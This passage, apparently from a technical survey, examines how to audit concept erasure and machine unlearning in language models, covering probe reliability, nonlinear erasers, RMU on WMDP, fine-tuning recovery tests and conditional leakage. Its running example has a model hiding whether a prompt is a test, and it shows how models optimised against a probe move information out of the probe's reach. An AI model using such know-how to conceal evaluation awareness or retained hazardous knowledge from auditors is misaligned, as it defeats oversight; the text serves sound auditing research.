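Erasers that use a probe to decide what to remove also depend on the probe having found the right features. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a probe can put weight on correlated features even when the variable's own features would give it perfect accuracy. This happens because a linear classifier trained for long enough on separable data tends towards the boundary with the widest margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest example. If a correlated feature widens that margin, the classifier uses it.

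Suppose a model has a gender activation $g$ and a profession activation $p$. Most women have $g=3$ and most men have $g=-3$, and both groups include nurses ($p=1$) and surgeons ($p=-1$). A few people have a weaker gender signal, $g=1$ for women and $g=-1$ for men, and all of these women are nurses and all of these men are surgeons. A probe that predicts gender from $g$ alone is always right, with a margin of 1. A probe that gives $g$ and $p$ equal weight is also always right, with a margin of 1.41, the widest possible.

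INLP would therefore remove the direction in which $g$ and $p$ rise together, and the profession activation would become $(p-g)/2$. For the women with $g=3$, this is −1 for nurses and −2 for surgeons. For the men with $g=-3$, it is 2 for nurses and 1 for surgeons. A profession classifier that uses the sign of this activation did not use gender before the edit, but now it labels all of these women surgeons and all of these men nurses. Kumar and colleagues proved that later projections cannot undo this kind of mixing.

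Their proofs assume a fixed representation with separate activations for the variable and the task. Their experiments drop that assumption and use RoBERTa, an older language model, on three real datasets. In one dataset, the task was to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, and the variable to remove was the presence of negation words such as "never". They started from classifiers trained to ignore the variable, so removing it correctly should have changed almost nothing. After enough rounds of INLP, the contradiction classifier was guessing at random at every nonzero level of correlation they tried between negation and contradiction. It stayed above chance only when the two were uncorrelated.

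Stopping early can increase the classifier's reliance on the variable. On a synthetic dataset where the task label and the variable agreed 80% of the time, task accuracy began to drop, the usual signal to stop, at about the seventh projection. By then, changing the variable in the input moved the classifier's output probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before any editing.

Adversarial training can also fail to remove information even when the adversary is perfectly trained. Kumar and colleagues describe two encoders that leave the adversary equally accurate, though one has dropped gender and the other still uses it. The second can have a wider margin on the main task, so training may produce that one. On two sets of tweets, adversarial training did not significantly reduce how much the classifier relied on gender or race.

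Correlation also changes the score a probe should get after a perfect removal. If negation and contradiction agree on 80% of examples, a probe can still predict negation with 80% accuracy from a representation that holds only contradiction, so a score of 80% does not show whether any features specific to negation are left. A score of 50% would mean that the eraser had also removed much of the contradiction signal, or had scrambled the two signals. LEACE avoids the margin problem because it trains no classifier, but it too has to equalise the averages of every feature that correlates with the variable.

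### What a linearly guarded layer can pass on

When an eraser has worked exactly as intended, no linear probe can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess. Ravfogel and colleagues showed that later parts of the model may still reveal the erased variable, even if those parts are only a linear classifier with several classes.

In the earlier example with four clusters, test prompts sit at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and deployment prompts at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). A four-class linear classifier can use the cluster centres as its weights, so that each class's score is the dot product of the prompt's activations with that centre. A prompt at (1, 1) scores 2 for its own cluster, 0 for the two neighbouring clusters and −2 for the opposite one. Picking the highest score therefore identifies every prompt's cluster correctly. Anyone who sees the output can look up whether that cluster contains test or deployment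 prompts, and will always be right.

Every score in this example is linear, but picking the highest score is a nonlinear step, and it recovers the variable. A language model's last step is the same kind of choice, among tens of thousands of possible next words. A developer who has linearly guarded "this is a test" in the final layer therefore can't conclude that the model's words no longer depend on it. Ravfogel and colleagues' guarantee for yes/no classifiers does not extend to this case.

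### Nonlinear erasure

Recent erasers try to make the activations fully independent of the variable. One approach is to match the distributions of the two classes, using a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). With a kernel $k$ that measures how similar two activation vectors are, its square is

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb E\,k(t,t')+\mathbb E\,k(d,d')-2\,\mathbb E\,k(t,d),$$

where $t$ and $t'$ are the activations of two random test prompts and $d$ and $d'$ those of two random deployment prompts. If tests resemble one another more than they resemble deployment prompts, the result is positive. A kernel stands for a long list of nonlinear features, and MMD is the distance between the two classes' averages on those features. Equal averages of the raw activations rule out linear leakage. With a Gaussian kernel, equal averages on the kernel's features mean that the distributions are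 identical, which rules out leakage to any decoder.

Another approach is to minimise the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which measures whether prompts with similar activations also tend to have similar labels. For $n$ prompts, the usual estimate is $\mathrm{tr}(KHLH)/n^2$, where $K$ and $L$ are matrices of the similarities between activations and between labels, and $H$ subtracts the averages. HSIC also works for variables with many values. For a variable coded 0 or 1, if the similarity of two labels is their product, HSIC equals $p^2(1-p)^2\,\mathrm{MMD}^2$, where $p$ is the share of prompts that are tests, so minimising HSIC also minimises MMD.

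These guarantees concern a value of exactly zero on unlimited data. Training also depends on the size of the penalty, which varies with the kernel's width. For the four clusters, a Gaussian kernel with a width of 1.4 gives a squared MMD of 0.40, while one ten times wider gives 0.0001. An eraser trained with the wider kernel would incur almost no penalty for keeping a variable that a small neural network could read perfectly. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* guards against this by summing five kernels of different widths.

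Akbari and colleagues explain that some earlier methods map the activations into a kernel's features and then erase information linearly there. This protects against decoders that are linear in those features, but a decoder that uses them nonlinearly may still recover the information. A probe with the same kernel would therefore score near chance even if the information remained, for the same reason that a linear probe does after LEACE.

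Three newer erasers illustrate what is now possible:

- *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* first applies a version of LEACE, then learns a projection that keeps a chosen number of dimensions and makes the MMD between the classes as small as possible.
- Obliviator, the eraser from Akbari and colleagues, works in rounds. It trains a small network to lower the HSIC between its output and the variable while keeping the output similar to the original activations. It then selects kernel features of that output that have no covariance with the variable and passes them to the next round.
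- *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses the activations and then reconstructs them. The decoder half receives the true value of the variable as an extra input, so the compressed version does not need to hold it, and an HSIC penalty discourages it from doing so.

Newer erasure methods hold up much better against fresh probes than older ones. After erasure with Obliviator, the strongest of ten neural and kernel probes scored close to the majority rate on all three text datasets tested. The best earlier methods left 12 to 14 points of leakage on a version of BERT fine-tuned for the task and 8 to 12 points on ordinary BERT. After erasure with the autoencoder, fresh probes on BERT's activations for short biographies predicted gender with about 56% accuracy, roughly two points above the majority rate.

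This is the strongest case for treating a near-chance score as evidence that the information is gone. The probes were new and came from several families, and some were quite unlike anything in the eraser's objective. Akbari and colleagues also report that even the training accuracy of a five-layer probe fell to near chance, which suggests that the two classes now overlap. But a probe that trains badly also has low training accuracy, so this is weaker evidence than it looks. A good result on one model also may not carry over to another. On activations from LLaMA, a newer language model, *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* compares the autoencoder with Obliviator at a gender accuracy of about 63%, well above the majority rate.

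A theorem shows that if the autoencoder reconstructs the activations perfectly and its compressed version is independent of the variable, no other independent representation computed from the activations can hold more information about them. But the proof assumes that everything worth keeping is independent of the variable, and gender and profession are not independent. The theorem also describes an ideal solution, and *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* acknowledges that training may not reach it. The theorem is a reason to try the method, but an auditor still has to test the trained eraser.

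### The price of a chance score

Overwriting every activation with zero would also defeat every probe, so the auditor has to know what else the edit removed. The table compares the erasers on BERT's activations for the biographies. The two papers used different probes and versions of the data, so small differences mean little. Always guessing the more common gender would be right about 54% of the time.

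| Eraser | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| Density matching, 150 dimensions kept | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| Density matching, 50 dimensions kept | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Obliviator, without profession labels | about 56% | about 56% |
| Obliviator, with profession labels | about 56% | about 61% |
| Autoencoder | about 56% | about 74% |

With density matching, removing the last 1.8 points of gender leakage lowered profession accuracy by 11.4 points. The autoencoder lowered it far less at a similar level of leakage, so most of the loss in the other rows came from the methods and was not necessary for removing gender.

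Some of the price is unavoidable when the variable and the task are correlated. Suppose race and sentiment labels agree on a share $\kappa$ of tweets, both are balanced, and a sentiment classifier with accuracy $a$ makes errors equally often whether or not they agree. Somebody who uses its output as a guess about race will be right with probability

$$\kappa a+(1-\kappa)(1-a).$$

Akbari and colleagues erased race from the activations of an emoji-prediction model until race accuracy was 55%, and varied how strongly race and sentiment were linked in the tweets. With no link, sentiment accuracy fell by less than a point, to 74.5%. When the labels agreed on 80% of tweets ($\kappa=0.8$), it fell from 72.4% to 57.8%. At that correlation, holding race accuracy to 55% means that sentiment accuracy cannot exceed about 58%.

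Removing the last few points of leakage also takes the most computing time. On BERT's activations without profession labels, Obliviator needed 22 seconds to lower the accuracy of gender prediction from 99.4% to 70%, but 324 seconds to lower it from 60% to chance. A developer under time pressure may stop at 60%, and a weak probe could then reach only 54%.

Anyone who reports that a probe scores near chance on an edited representation should also report accuracy on the tasks the edit was meant to preserve. If that accuracy has collapsed too, the probe's score is believable, but the edited model may be useless. If it is almost unchanged even though the task is strongly correlated with the variable the edit was meant to remove, the auditor should suspect that the probe missed information that is still there.

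### Which probe counts

Optimising a model against a probe can move information to where that probe does not read it. The score of a probe that took part in the edit is therefore no more than a progress report on the optimisation. The probe that counts has to meet these conditions:

1. **The edit is frozen before the probe's training starts.** The developer hands over the final weights and eraser, and changes nothing afterwards. This removes the moving target, which is probably why the adversary in the tweet experiment scored only 49.0% when an attacker with the same architecture reached 56.0%.
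2. **The probe is fresh.** It starts from new random weights, with several restarts. The auditor can also continue training the developer's adversary on the frozen activations, since any probe that succeeds disproves the claim, but its failure adds little.
3. **The probe is independent of the edit.** The auditor, not the developer, chooses the probe families and settings, and includes some that the eraser's objective does not resemble. After INLP or LEACE, that means nonlinear probes. After an eraser based on Gaussian kernels, it means neural networks, nearest neighbours and kernels of other widths.
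4. **The data are independent too.** The probe's prompts must be new not only to the fitting of the eraser but also to the choice of its strength and stopping point.

The conditions apply whenever someone used a probe to choose the edit, even if the training loss didn't include the probe. A developer who trains ten models normally and releases the one with the lowest probe score has also optimised against that probe, though much less intensively.

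An auditor's own probes can lose their independence in the same way. If the auditor reports that a kernel probe reached 58% accuracy and the developer adjusts the edit until that probe fails, the probe has become part of the removal method. To prepare for this, the auditor can leave one probe family and one set of prompts out of every interim report, and state in the final report how many versions of the edit the developer submitted.

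## Auditing language models after unlearning

Until now the target variable has mostly been a property of the prompt, such as whether it is a test. Unlearning targets facts stored in a model's weights, and these facts show up in the activations only when the model retrieves them. An auditor can train a probe to predict the correct answer to a multiple-choice question, for example. But if the probe fails, the model has either lost the fact or not retrieved it on that prompt.

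### The WMDP probe

Later studies keep returning to an audit from 2024 in *The WMDP Benchmark*. The team behind the benchmark proposed an unlearning method called representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text. The developer picks one layer and a fixed random direction $u$, then fine-tunes the model to minimise

$$\mathbb E_{\text{hazardous}}\lVert h(t)-c\,u\rVert^2+\alpha\,\mathbb E_{\text{harmless}}\lVert h(t)-h_0(t)\rVert^2,$$

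where $h(t)$ is the layer's activation vector at token $t$, $h_0(t)$ is the same vector in the original model, and $c$ and $\alpha$ are constants. Training pulls the activations for hazardous text towards a single long vector and holds those for harmless text, taken from Wikipedia, where they were. It changes the weights of only three layers, the chosen one and the two before it.

RMU lowered the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, a 32-layer model, from 63.7% to 31.2% on the biology questions. Guessing gives 25%. The model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell by only one point.

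A model can contain information that its answers don't reveal, so the team also trained a four-way linear probe at every layer to predict which option was correct. They trained it on half of the questions and tested it on the other half. The probes scored only slightly above the 25% expected by chance, on both biology and cybersecurity questions and for models of different sizes.

This audit met most of the conditions for treating a probe's accuracy as evidence. RMU does not train against a probe, the probes were new, and the test questions were held out. But the probes had little training data. The biology set has fewer than 1,300 questions, so a probe with 16,384 weights (four options times 4,096 activations) had fewer than 650 labels to learn from.

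RMU's objective also makes a low score unsurprising. If training succeeded completely, every token of hazardous text would have the same activations at the chosen layer, and no decoder could read anything from that layer or later ones. But 29 of the 32 layers would keep their original weights. The layers before the edit would also produce the same activations as in the original model, so unlearning could not explain a chance score there. The WMDP paper says that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it" because it changes only three layers. The paper leaves fine-tuning attacks out of its threat model on the grounds that a company serving a closed model can always apply unlearning as the last step.

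### Knowledge in the weights

A probe can detect only information that is present in the activations the network computes for a given prompt. Suppose a late layer stores the year the World Health Organization was founded and outputs it when earlier layers pass on a recognisable question about it. If an early layer now outputs noise, the year never reaches the activations, and probe accuracy is near chance at every layer. The weights that store the year are unchanged, however, and repairing the early layer would let the model recall it again. Deeb and Roger therefore argue that probes are not powerful enough to detect information in the weights. Researchers have also recovered supposedly unlearned knowledge from models by prompting alone.

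Deeb and Roger test whether they can restore the information that unlearning was meant to remove. Their test needs independent facts, so that nobody could guess one from the others.

1. The developer unlearns all of the facts.
2. The auditor splits them at random into a training set and a test set.
3. The auditor fine-tunes the unlearned model on the training facts.
4. The auditor measures its accuracy on the test facts.

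The fine-tuning cannot teach the model the test facts, so if accuracy on them rises, the model still held them and the fine-tuning has undone whatever was hiding them.

They ran this test mainly on Llama 3 8B, with 628 training facts and 157 test facts at a time. Three of their datasets contain facts that models learn in pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, MMLU questions grouped by subject, and WMDP questions with overlapping questions removed. Besides RMU, they tested training on wrong answers and gradient difference, which raises the loss on the text to be forgotten and lowers it on other text. They chose the strength of each method so that accuracy on other material fell by at most 5%.

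On all three datasets, the unlearned models recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model had after the same fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger also tested the RMU version of Zephyr-7B that the WMDP team had released, and it regained most of its lost accuracy. RMU had removed little of the knowledge, even though a linear probe could no longer detect it.

The 88% recovery rate slightly overstates the recovery because it includes correct guesses. If the original model scores 60% on four-option questions, a model that has lost all the information still scores 25% by guessing, which is a recovery rate of 42%. A recovery rate of 88% then means an accuracy of 52.8%, which recovers 79% of the original model's advantage over guessing.

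The results were different for facts learned by fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger invented people with random birth years, taught them to the model and then applied the same three methods. After RMU, retraining again recovered most of the accuracy. After the other two methods, the recovery rate was below 35%, which is close to guessing if the original model knew nearly all the birth years. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts superficially, which makes them easy to unlearn. Many benchmarks teach a model invented facts by fine-tuning before unlearning them, so they may make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for knowledge from pretraining.

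Deeb and Roger also ran a positive control. They taught a model random birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by training only the second half, so the weights that stored the birthdays could not have changed during unlearning. Accuracy on the targeted birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%, so the test can detect hidden knowledge when it is known to be there.

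Like a probe, this test is conclusive only when it recovers information. Failing to recover the test facts would not prove that they had been removed, because each fact could be stored in a different place, and uncovering the training facts would then leave the test facts hidden.

### Decoders that write out the answer

Knowledge can also survive in an unlearned model's activations in a form that a four-way probe misses. In September 2026, Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a decoder for each layer to write out answers in words, using three benchmarks.

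| Benchmark | Model | Material to be forgotten | How they scored the decoder's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 400 question–answer pairs about 20 fictitious authors | Whether it implies the true answer, as judged by a separate model |
| MUSE-News | Llama-2-7B | 100 news articles, and 100 questions on BBC news | Overlap with the true wording or keywords |
| WMDP-Bio | Zephyr-7B | Hazardous biology, reworded from multiple choice into open questions | A grade from 1 to 4, given by a language model |

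RMU was tested on TOFU and WMDP-Bio. Most of the other methods, such as gradient difference and negative preference optimisation (NPO), train on the model's outputs. NPO treats the answers to be forgotten as examples to avoid.

For each layer $\ell$, the decoder is a matrix $W$ with one row for every token in the vocabulary. It starts as a copy of the unlearned model's output layer, and training adjusts it to minimise

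$$\mathbb E\Big[-\sum_t\log P_W\big(a_t\mid h_\ell(q,a_{<t})\big)\Big],$$

where $q$ is a question, $a_t$ is the $t$-th token of its answer, and $h_\ell$ is the layer's activation vector after the model has read the question and the answer so far. The model's own weights stay fixed. Reisizadeh and colleagues trained each decoder on 80% of the material and tested it on the other 20%. Training ran for up to 50 passes through the data and stopped early if there was no improvement for three.

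On TOFU, the decoders recovered more information than the models' outputs revealed for almost every unlearning method. On MUSE-News, all the methods reduced word-for-word copying in the outputs to nearly zero, but the decoders still recovered a significant amount of the articles' wording from several layers. In one example, the question was what year a certain party took place. Three unlearned models answered 2004, 2001 and 2000, but the decoder at layer 28, three layers before the last, gave the correct answer, 2005, for all three.

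On WMDP-Bio, RMU performed best when measured with multiple-choice questions, leaving Zephyr-7B with 31.2% accuracy, compared with 42.5% for NPO and 41.6% for a simplified version of NPO. But the decoders recovered substantially more information from the RMU model than from the others. A linear probe and a linear decoder thus gave opposite results for the same method and subject.

The decoder is no more flexible in shape than the WMDP probe, since both are linear maps of one layer's activations. It differs in what surrounds the map:

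- **Starting point.** A four-way probe has to learn from scratch which activations go with which letter. The decoder begins with the model's own output layer, which already links activations to words, and only has to correct for the change of layer and for the unlearning.
- **Size.** With 4,096 activations and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the decoder has about 131 million weights, 8,000 times as many as the four-way probe.
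- **Labels.** A multiple-choice question gives a probe one label with four possible values. A written answer gives the decoder a label for every token.
- **Generation.** When the decoder has chosen a token, the model reads it and computes new activations for the next one. The decoder can therefore draw on the model's remaining computation at every step.

The decoder also answered open questions, whereas the WMDP probe chose among answer options. Reisizadeh and colleagues changed all of these things at once, so their results do not show which change revealed the information that remained after RMU. They call generative probing a strictly stronger measure. It can represent everything the WMDP probe can, because a map to the whole vocabulary includes a map to four letters. But a trained decoder is not necessarily a stronger measure, since its 131 million weights can easily overfit.

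Reisizadeh and colleagues did not run their decoders on a model that had never seen the facts, so we can't tell how much of a decoder's score comes from sensible guessing. This is more of a problem on TOFU because they split the data by question–answer pair rather than by author. Each author has 20 pairs, so a random split would put almost every author on both sides, and the decoder could learn an author's nationality or genre from the training answers and use it on the test questions. On WMDP-Bio, a decoder could get partial credit using general biology. The comparison between methods is safer because the questions and split were the same for every method.

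### Knowledge the test may supply

An auditor who fine-tunes a model, or trains a large decoder on it, may introduce the knowledge that they then report finding. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) make this their main objection in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's 200 fictitious authors and fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small language model released before TOFU existed, on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Its accuracy on the remaining questions rose significantly, although it could not already have held any information about these authors. The questions must share patterns that help a model to guess. If an auditor had seen the same rise in an unlearned model, they might have taken it for recovered knowledge.

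Feng and colleagues recommend that evaluators state an "injection budget", a limit on how much information the test may add. Counting the decoder's weights cannot settle whether the test has added information. The answer key to 1,300 four-option questions takes only 2,600 bits, so a decoder with 131 million weights could store it 50,000 times at one bit per weight. The auditor has to rule out injection by controlling what the decoder's training data contain.

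Deeb and Roger made the facts independent so that fine-tuning on some would not teach the model the others, and they checked this on a model that had never learned the birthdays. After the same fine-tuning, its best accuracy on the test birthdays was 31.2%. Much of the excess over the 25% expected by chance is probably luck, because they took the best result over several learning rates and training lengths. Recovery on the same birthdays was high after unlearning with RMU, and newly taught facts cannot explain that failure. The check covers only invented facts. The experiment included no comparable model without knowledge of the real events or real biology, so some of the recovery there may come from better guessing.

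Experiments that use very little training data also answer the objection. Feng and colleagues describe an RMU model that scored 29.9% on WMDP's biology questions. After fine-tuning on five examples of material that the model was meant to keep, it scored 62.4%, compared with 64.4% for the original model. The test has fewer than 1,300 questions, so the model gained about 400 correct answers. Five examples on other topics could not have taught it 400 facts about hazardous biology.

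If a model without the facts is available, the auditor can run the same procedure on it and subtract its score. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measure, Don't Optimize* for models unlearned on TOFU. They fine-tuned each model on some of the forgotten authors and tested it on others, then did the same with a model trained on everything except the forgotten authors. They counted as recovery only the amount by which the unlearned model outscored this second model. The same subtraction would work for the decoders on TOFU and MUSE-News.

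Feng and colleagues also found that the result of an audit can depend on the answer format. A multiple-choice question can be scored by comparing the probabilities a model gives to the four letters or to the four answers written out in words. After they fine-tuned unlearned models, accuracy on the biology questions tended to return to its original level when they compared letters, but often did not when they compared written answers, especially for NPO. In the decoder experiment, unlearning with RMU had looked thorough when scored on letters, but the information leaked in open answers. An auditor who uses a single format can therefore err in either direction, and Feng and colleagues recommend reporting leakage in several formats.

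### Comparing with a retrained model

Developers often say that unlearning should produce the model that would have resulted from training without the forgotten data. An auditor who can train that model can compare probe accuracy with this never-taught control, described earlier, instead of with chance. *Erased, but Not Gone* makes this comparison for image classifiers. Yong, Ong and Chan removed one of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, then trained a linear probe on each network's activations with the original labels for all ten classes.

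The probe recognised 98.2% of the forgotten class in the original network and 45.1% in a network retrained without that class. A probe given labelled examples could still learn much of the class from the retrained network's general visual features. Four unlearning methods reduced the network's own accuracy on the class to zero or almost zero, but probes still scored between 70% and 83%.

A fifth method, SCRUB, worked by this measure: it reached 46.0%, within a percentage point of the result from retraining, and kept the probe's accuracy on the other classes at 98.1%. Yong and colleagues then made further comparisons, using ten retrained networks to show how much the results of retraining vary by chance.

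| Measure | Retrained networks | SCRUB |
|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy on the forgotten class | 45.1% | 46.0% |
| Similarity to retrained networks on the forgotten class | 0.78 to 0.84 | 0.52 |
| Agreement in direction of change on the other classes | 0.44 to 0.65 | −0.28 |
| Passes through the data needed to relearn the class from five images | 44 to 48 | 4 to 5 |

The similarity measure, centred kernel alignment, compares which images have similar activations in each of two networks. A score of 1 means a perfect match. The direction of change is the average shift in activations from the original network. On the remaining classes, SCRUB's average shift was partly opposite to that of retraining.

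These differences refute a claim that SCRUB is equivalent to retraining, but they are weaker evidence that the network retains information about the forgotten class. A network can also differ from a retrained one because the unlearning method damaged it. The fast relearning is especially easy to misread. By the time SCRUB's network recognised the forgotten class again, its accuracy on all the other classes was 0%, so it had apparently learned to give the same answer to nearly everything. Another method, SSD, is a better example of retained knowledge because its network relearned the class in 25 to 35 passes and still classified about 80% of the other images correctly. Only seven of the ten retrained networks relearned the class at all, and they all took longer.

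A match between an unlearned language model and a retrained one can also mislead an auditor who compares the two only on familiar wording. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) taught made-up facts to nine small language models, with five random seeds each. For each of the 45 combinations, they also trained a reference model on the same text without the facts to be forgotten. They produced 820 unlearned models. They use "probes" to mean test phrasings of a fact, not classifiers trained on activations.

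Many of the unlearned models met a common criterion of success by giving nearly the same predictions as the reference on the phrasings used in training and unlearning. Yang and Yeung then tested paraphrases that had been used in neither. On these, the models that had met the criterion had a loss 2.82 nats lower than if they had never learned the facts, which corresponds to a probability about 17 times higher. That difference is about three times the 0.93 nats by which two retrained references can differ on a single fact through chance alone. Methods that train on particular sentences, including NPO, mostly suppressed only those sentences. Methods that edit the weights directly made the models forget the paraphrases too, but damaged knowledge the models were meant to keep.

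An auditor who probes activations should therefore hold out wordings as well as facts.

Yang and Yeung also built a test that does not need the reference. For each fact to be forgotten, it subtracts the base model's loss on a paraphrase from the unlearned model's loss. The base model never learned these facts. The test does the same for made-up facts that neither model was taught, then checks whether the forgotten facts have unusually low differences. The first version used four facts of each kind and rejected none of the 820 models, because its p-values could not get low enough. Eight values can be divided into two groups of four in 70 ways, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/70, or about 0.014, while the correction for testing up to 20 models at once required a p-value of at most 0.0025. With 16 untaught facts, the smallest possible p-value was 1/4,845, and the test rejected 498 models.

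In validation on models with known histories, this second version rejected the model that still had the facts in all 45 cases and accepted the retrained reference in 44. Passing did not prove that an unlearned model had forgotten the facts, though. Of the 322 unlearned models that passed, only 28% were equivalent to a model that had never learned the facts, allowing for the usual variation between references.

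The retrained reference also helped show that a proposed criterion was bad. Yang and Yeung had considered certifying any model that passed this test and kept damage to other knowledge within fixed limits, but the retrained reference met the full standard in 1 case out of 45. Anyone who sets a pass mark for unlearning can check it against a retrained reference before applying it.

Auditors rarely have a retrained reference for knowledge that a large language model learned in pretraining, because they would have to repeat the pretraining without the hazardous text. They can easily build one for facts they taught by fine-tuning, but Deeb and Roger's results on birthdays suggest that such facts are easier to remove. Good references therefore tend to exist for the less realistic case. For knowledge like that in WMDP, retraining on independent facts is a more practical test, but it controls less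 well for guessing.

### Forecasting what fine-tuning will recover

Fine-tuning every unlearned model takes a lot of compute, so it would help to be able to predict the result from an internal measurement that takes less. Song and colleagues tested whether this is possible on 398 publicly released models that other researchers had unlearned on TOFU with eight methods.

Their measurement needs no trained probe. It multiplies the activations of a middle or late layer by a matrix that approximates the average effect of the remaining layers, then applies the model's output layer to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. They calculated this matrix from generic text, so it could not have absorbed the answers from labelled examples. They asked questions that refer to a forgotten author without giving the name, and set aside those where the model named the author anyway. On the rest, they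 counted how often part of the name was among the ten highest-scoring tokens. If $A$ is this share, the final score is

$$\frac{A_{\text{unlearned}}-A_{\text{never taught}}}{A_{\text{original}}-A_{\text{never taught}}},$$

which is 0 for a model that never saw the authors and 1 for the model before unlearning.

The median score was 0.69, and 85% of the unlearned models had more access to the names than the never-taught model. Scores differed widely by method, with a median of 0.88 for RMU and 0.00 for NPO. Yang and Yeung's paraphrases suggest that, for NPO, even a score of zero does not guarantee that the information is gone.

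Song and colleagues then fine-tuned some of the models on some of the forgotten authors and measured recovery on the others. Models with higher scores needed fewer steps to recover (a rank correlation of −0.70) and recovered more facts beyond what the never-taught model gained (0.35). Among models unlearned by the same method, a version of the score that also included a search for words from the answers had a correlation of 0.71 with the number of facts recovered. But the correlation with recovery was only 0.18 among models that had passed TOFU's usual test of forgetting, which are the models for which a developer is most likely to claim removal.

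The score did not predict which facts would return. Song and colleagues compared facts that came back with facts that stayed hidden, and the version of the score they had fixed in advance ranked a pair correctly 50.4% of the time, close to chance. They suggest that unlearning by fine-tuning disables a retrieval route shared by many facts, so the score reflects the state of that route rather than of any single fact. If so, an auditor who finds no trace of a particular fact has little evidence about whether it can be recovered.

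Song and colleagues identified some RMU models in which a separate causal test indicated deep removal. These models scored 0.05, and none of their facts came back. RMU models with shallow removal scored 0.59, and 69.5% of their facts came back. A method's settings can matter as much as the choice of method, so audit results for one RMU model do not carry over to another. The facts tested were learned through fine-tuning, and the same settings might fail on knowledge from pretraining.

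Song and colleagues next added their own score to the unlearning objective as a penalty. With the strongest penalty, the score fell from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of facts that came back after fine-tuning rose from 28.3% to 38.7%. The models had learned to keep the names out of the places the score measures, much as the encoder in the tweet experiment learned to defeat its adversary.

Reisizadeh and colleagues had more success with a similar idea. Their unlearning method adds to NPO a penalty for information that decoders can recover from several layers, and it keeps training the decoders so that they stay close to their best. After 75 steps of fine-tuning on part of the forgotten news articles, the model scored 26.8 on reproducing their wording, compared with 41.5 for NPO alone. On TOFU, however, both methods scored 20.4 after fine-tuning. The results may differ from Song and colleagues'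 partly because a decoder that keeps training can follow information as it moves, while Song and colleagues' measurement is a fixed formula. In both studies, the informative test was fine-tuning, which was not part of the unlearning objective.

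## Testing within subgroups

Most of the audits so far scored each probe on all of its held-out data at once. A probe's overall accuracy can be at chance even when the variable is readable within parts of the data.

In the extreme case, suppose that half of a model's prompts ask for code, and that half of the prompts in each group are tests. Let $W$ be 1 for coding prompts and $Z$ be 1 for tests, with both 0 otherwise. The model has a single activation $H$ that stores their exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of the two is 1. Whichever value $H$ takes, the prompt is a test half the time, so $H$ is independent of $Z$ and no decoder that uses only $H$ can beat guessing. But a decoder that is also given $W$ can recover $Z$ every time. In bits, $I(H;Z)=0$ and $I(H;Z\mid W)=1$.

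This case is worse for the auditor than the earlier example with two activations and their product, where a better probe on the same activations would have succeeded. Here the missing information is outside the activation, and it is easy to get because an attacker can read it in the prompt and the model's later layers can read it from other tokens.

Averaging over groups can hide the leak again. If a probe uses this activation as its score, its AUROC is 0 on coding prompts and 1 on the others. The average is 0.5, so the auditor has to look at each group separately.

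### What the label already gives away

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* considers a hospital that wants to share an image model's activations for its chest radiographs so that others can train detectors for pneumothorax, or air around a lung. The hospital does not want to disclose which patients had a chest tube, because that reveals how they were treated. The tubes drain this air, so anyone who knows a patient's diagnosis can guess fairly well whether they had one. The paper calls this guess imputation, and calls whatever the activations add to it conditional leakage.

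The dataset, CANDID-PTX, has 19,237 radiographs from a hospital in New Zealand.

| | Chest tube | No chest tube |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 1,253 | 1,943 |
| No pneumothorax | 170 | 15,871 |
| Total | 1,423 | 17,814 |

Pneumothorax is present in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without. The difference, $\beta$, is about 0.77. Ranking the images by diagnosis alone, with ties counted as half, predicts the tube with an AUROC of

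$$\tfrac12+\tfrac{|\beta|}{2}\approx 0.886.$$

If the activations add no information beyond the diagnosis, no score computed from them can exceed this ceiling, so an attack that exceeds it proves conditional leakage.

An attack that scores below the ceiling doesn't show that the model has lost the information, because AUROC is an average over all pairs of one image with a tube and one without. Only 20% of these pairs have the same diagnosis. A score that ranked all of those correctly, but only 80% of the other pairs, would have an AUROC of about 0.84, which is below the ceiling, even though it perfectly separated images with a tube from those without one within each diagnosis.

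Conditional AUROC counts only the pairs that share a label. With $n_{wz}$ images that have label $w$ and attribute value $z$, and a score $s$ that may use the label,

$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{cond}}(s)=\sum_{w}v_w\,\mathrm{AUC}(s;Z\mid W=w),\qquad v_w=\frac{n_{w1}n_{w0}}{\sum_u n_{u1}n_{u0}}.$$

It is 0.5 for every score if the activations add nothing. In the radiographs, the two diagnosis groups get weights of 53% and 47%, although one has five times as many images as the other.

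Eid, Slim and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure*, compared an attacker's accuracy with the accuracy of guessing from the task label. Their system transmits compressed face images for smile detection and tries to remove gender from what the receiver passes on. The attacker predicted gender with 54.8% accuracy, while the best guess from the smile label alone was right 58.0% of the time. They concluded that the activations reveal no more about gender than the task prediction does, but an accuracy below the label's does not show this. The attacker was only 56.9% accurate on a version with no privacy mechanism, so that version would have passed the same test. The attacker could detect gender in some cases, since it reached 70.6% on another system.

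### Why global erasure leaves a conditional leak

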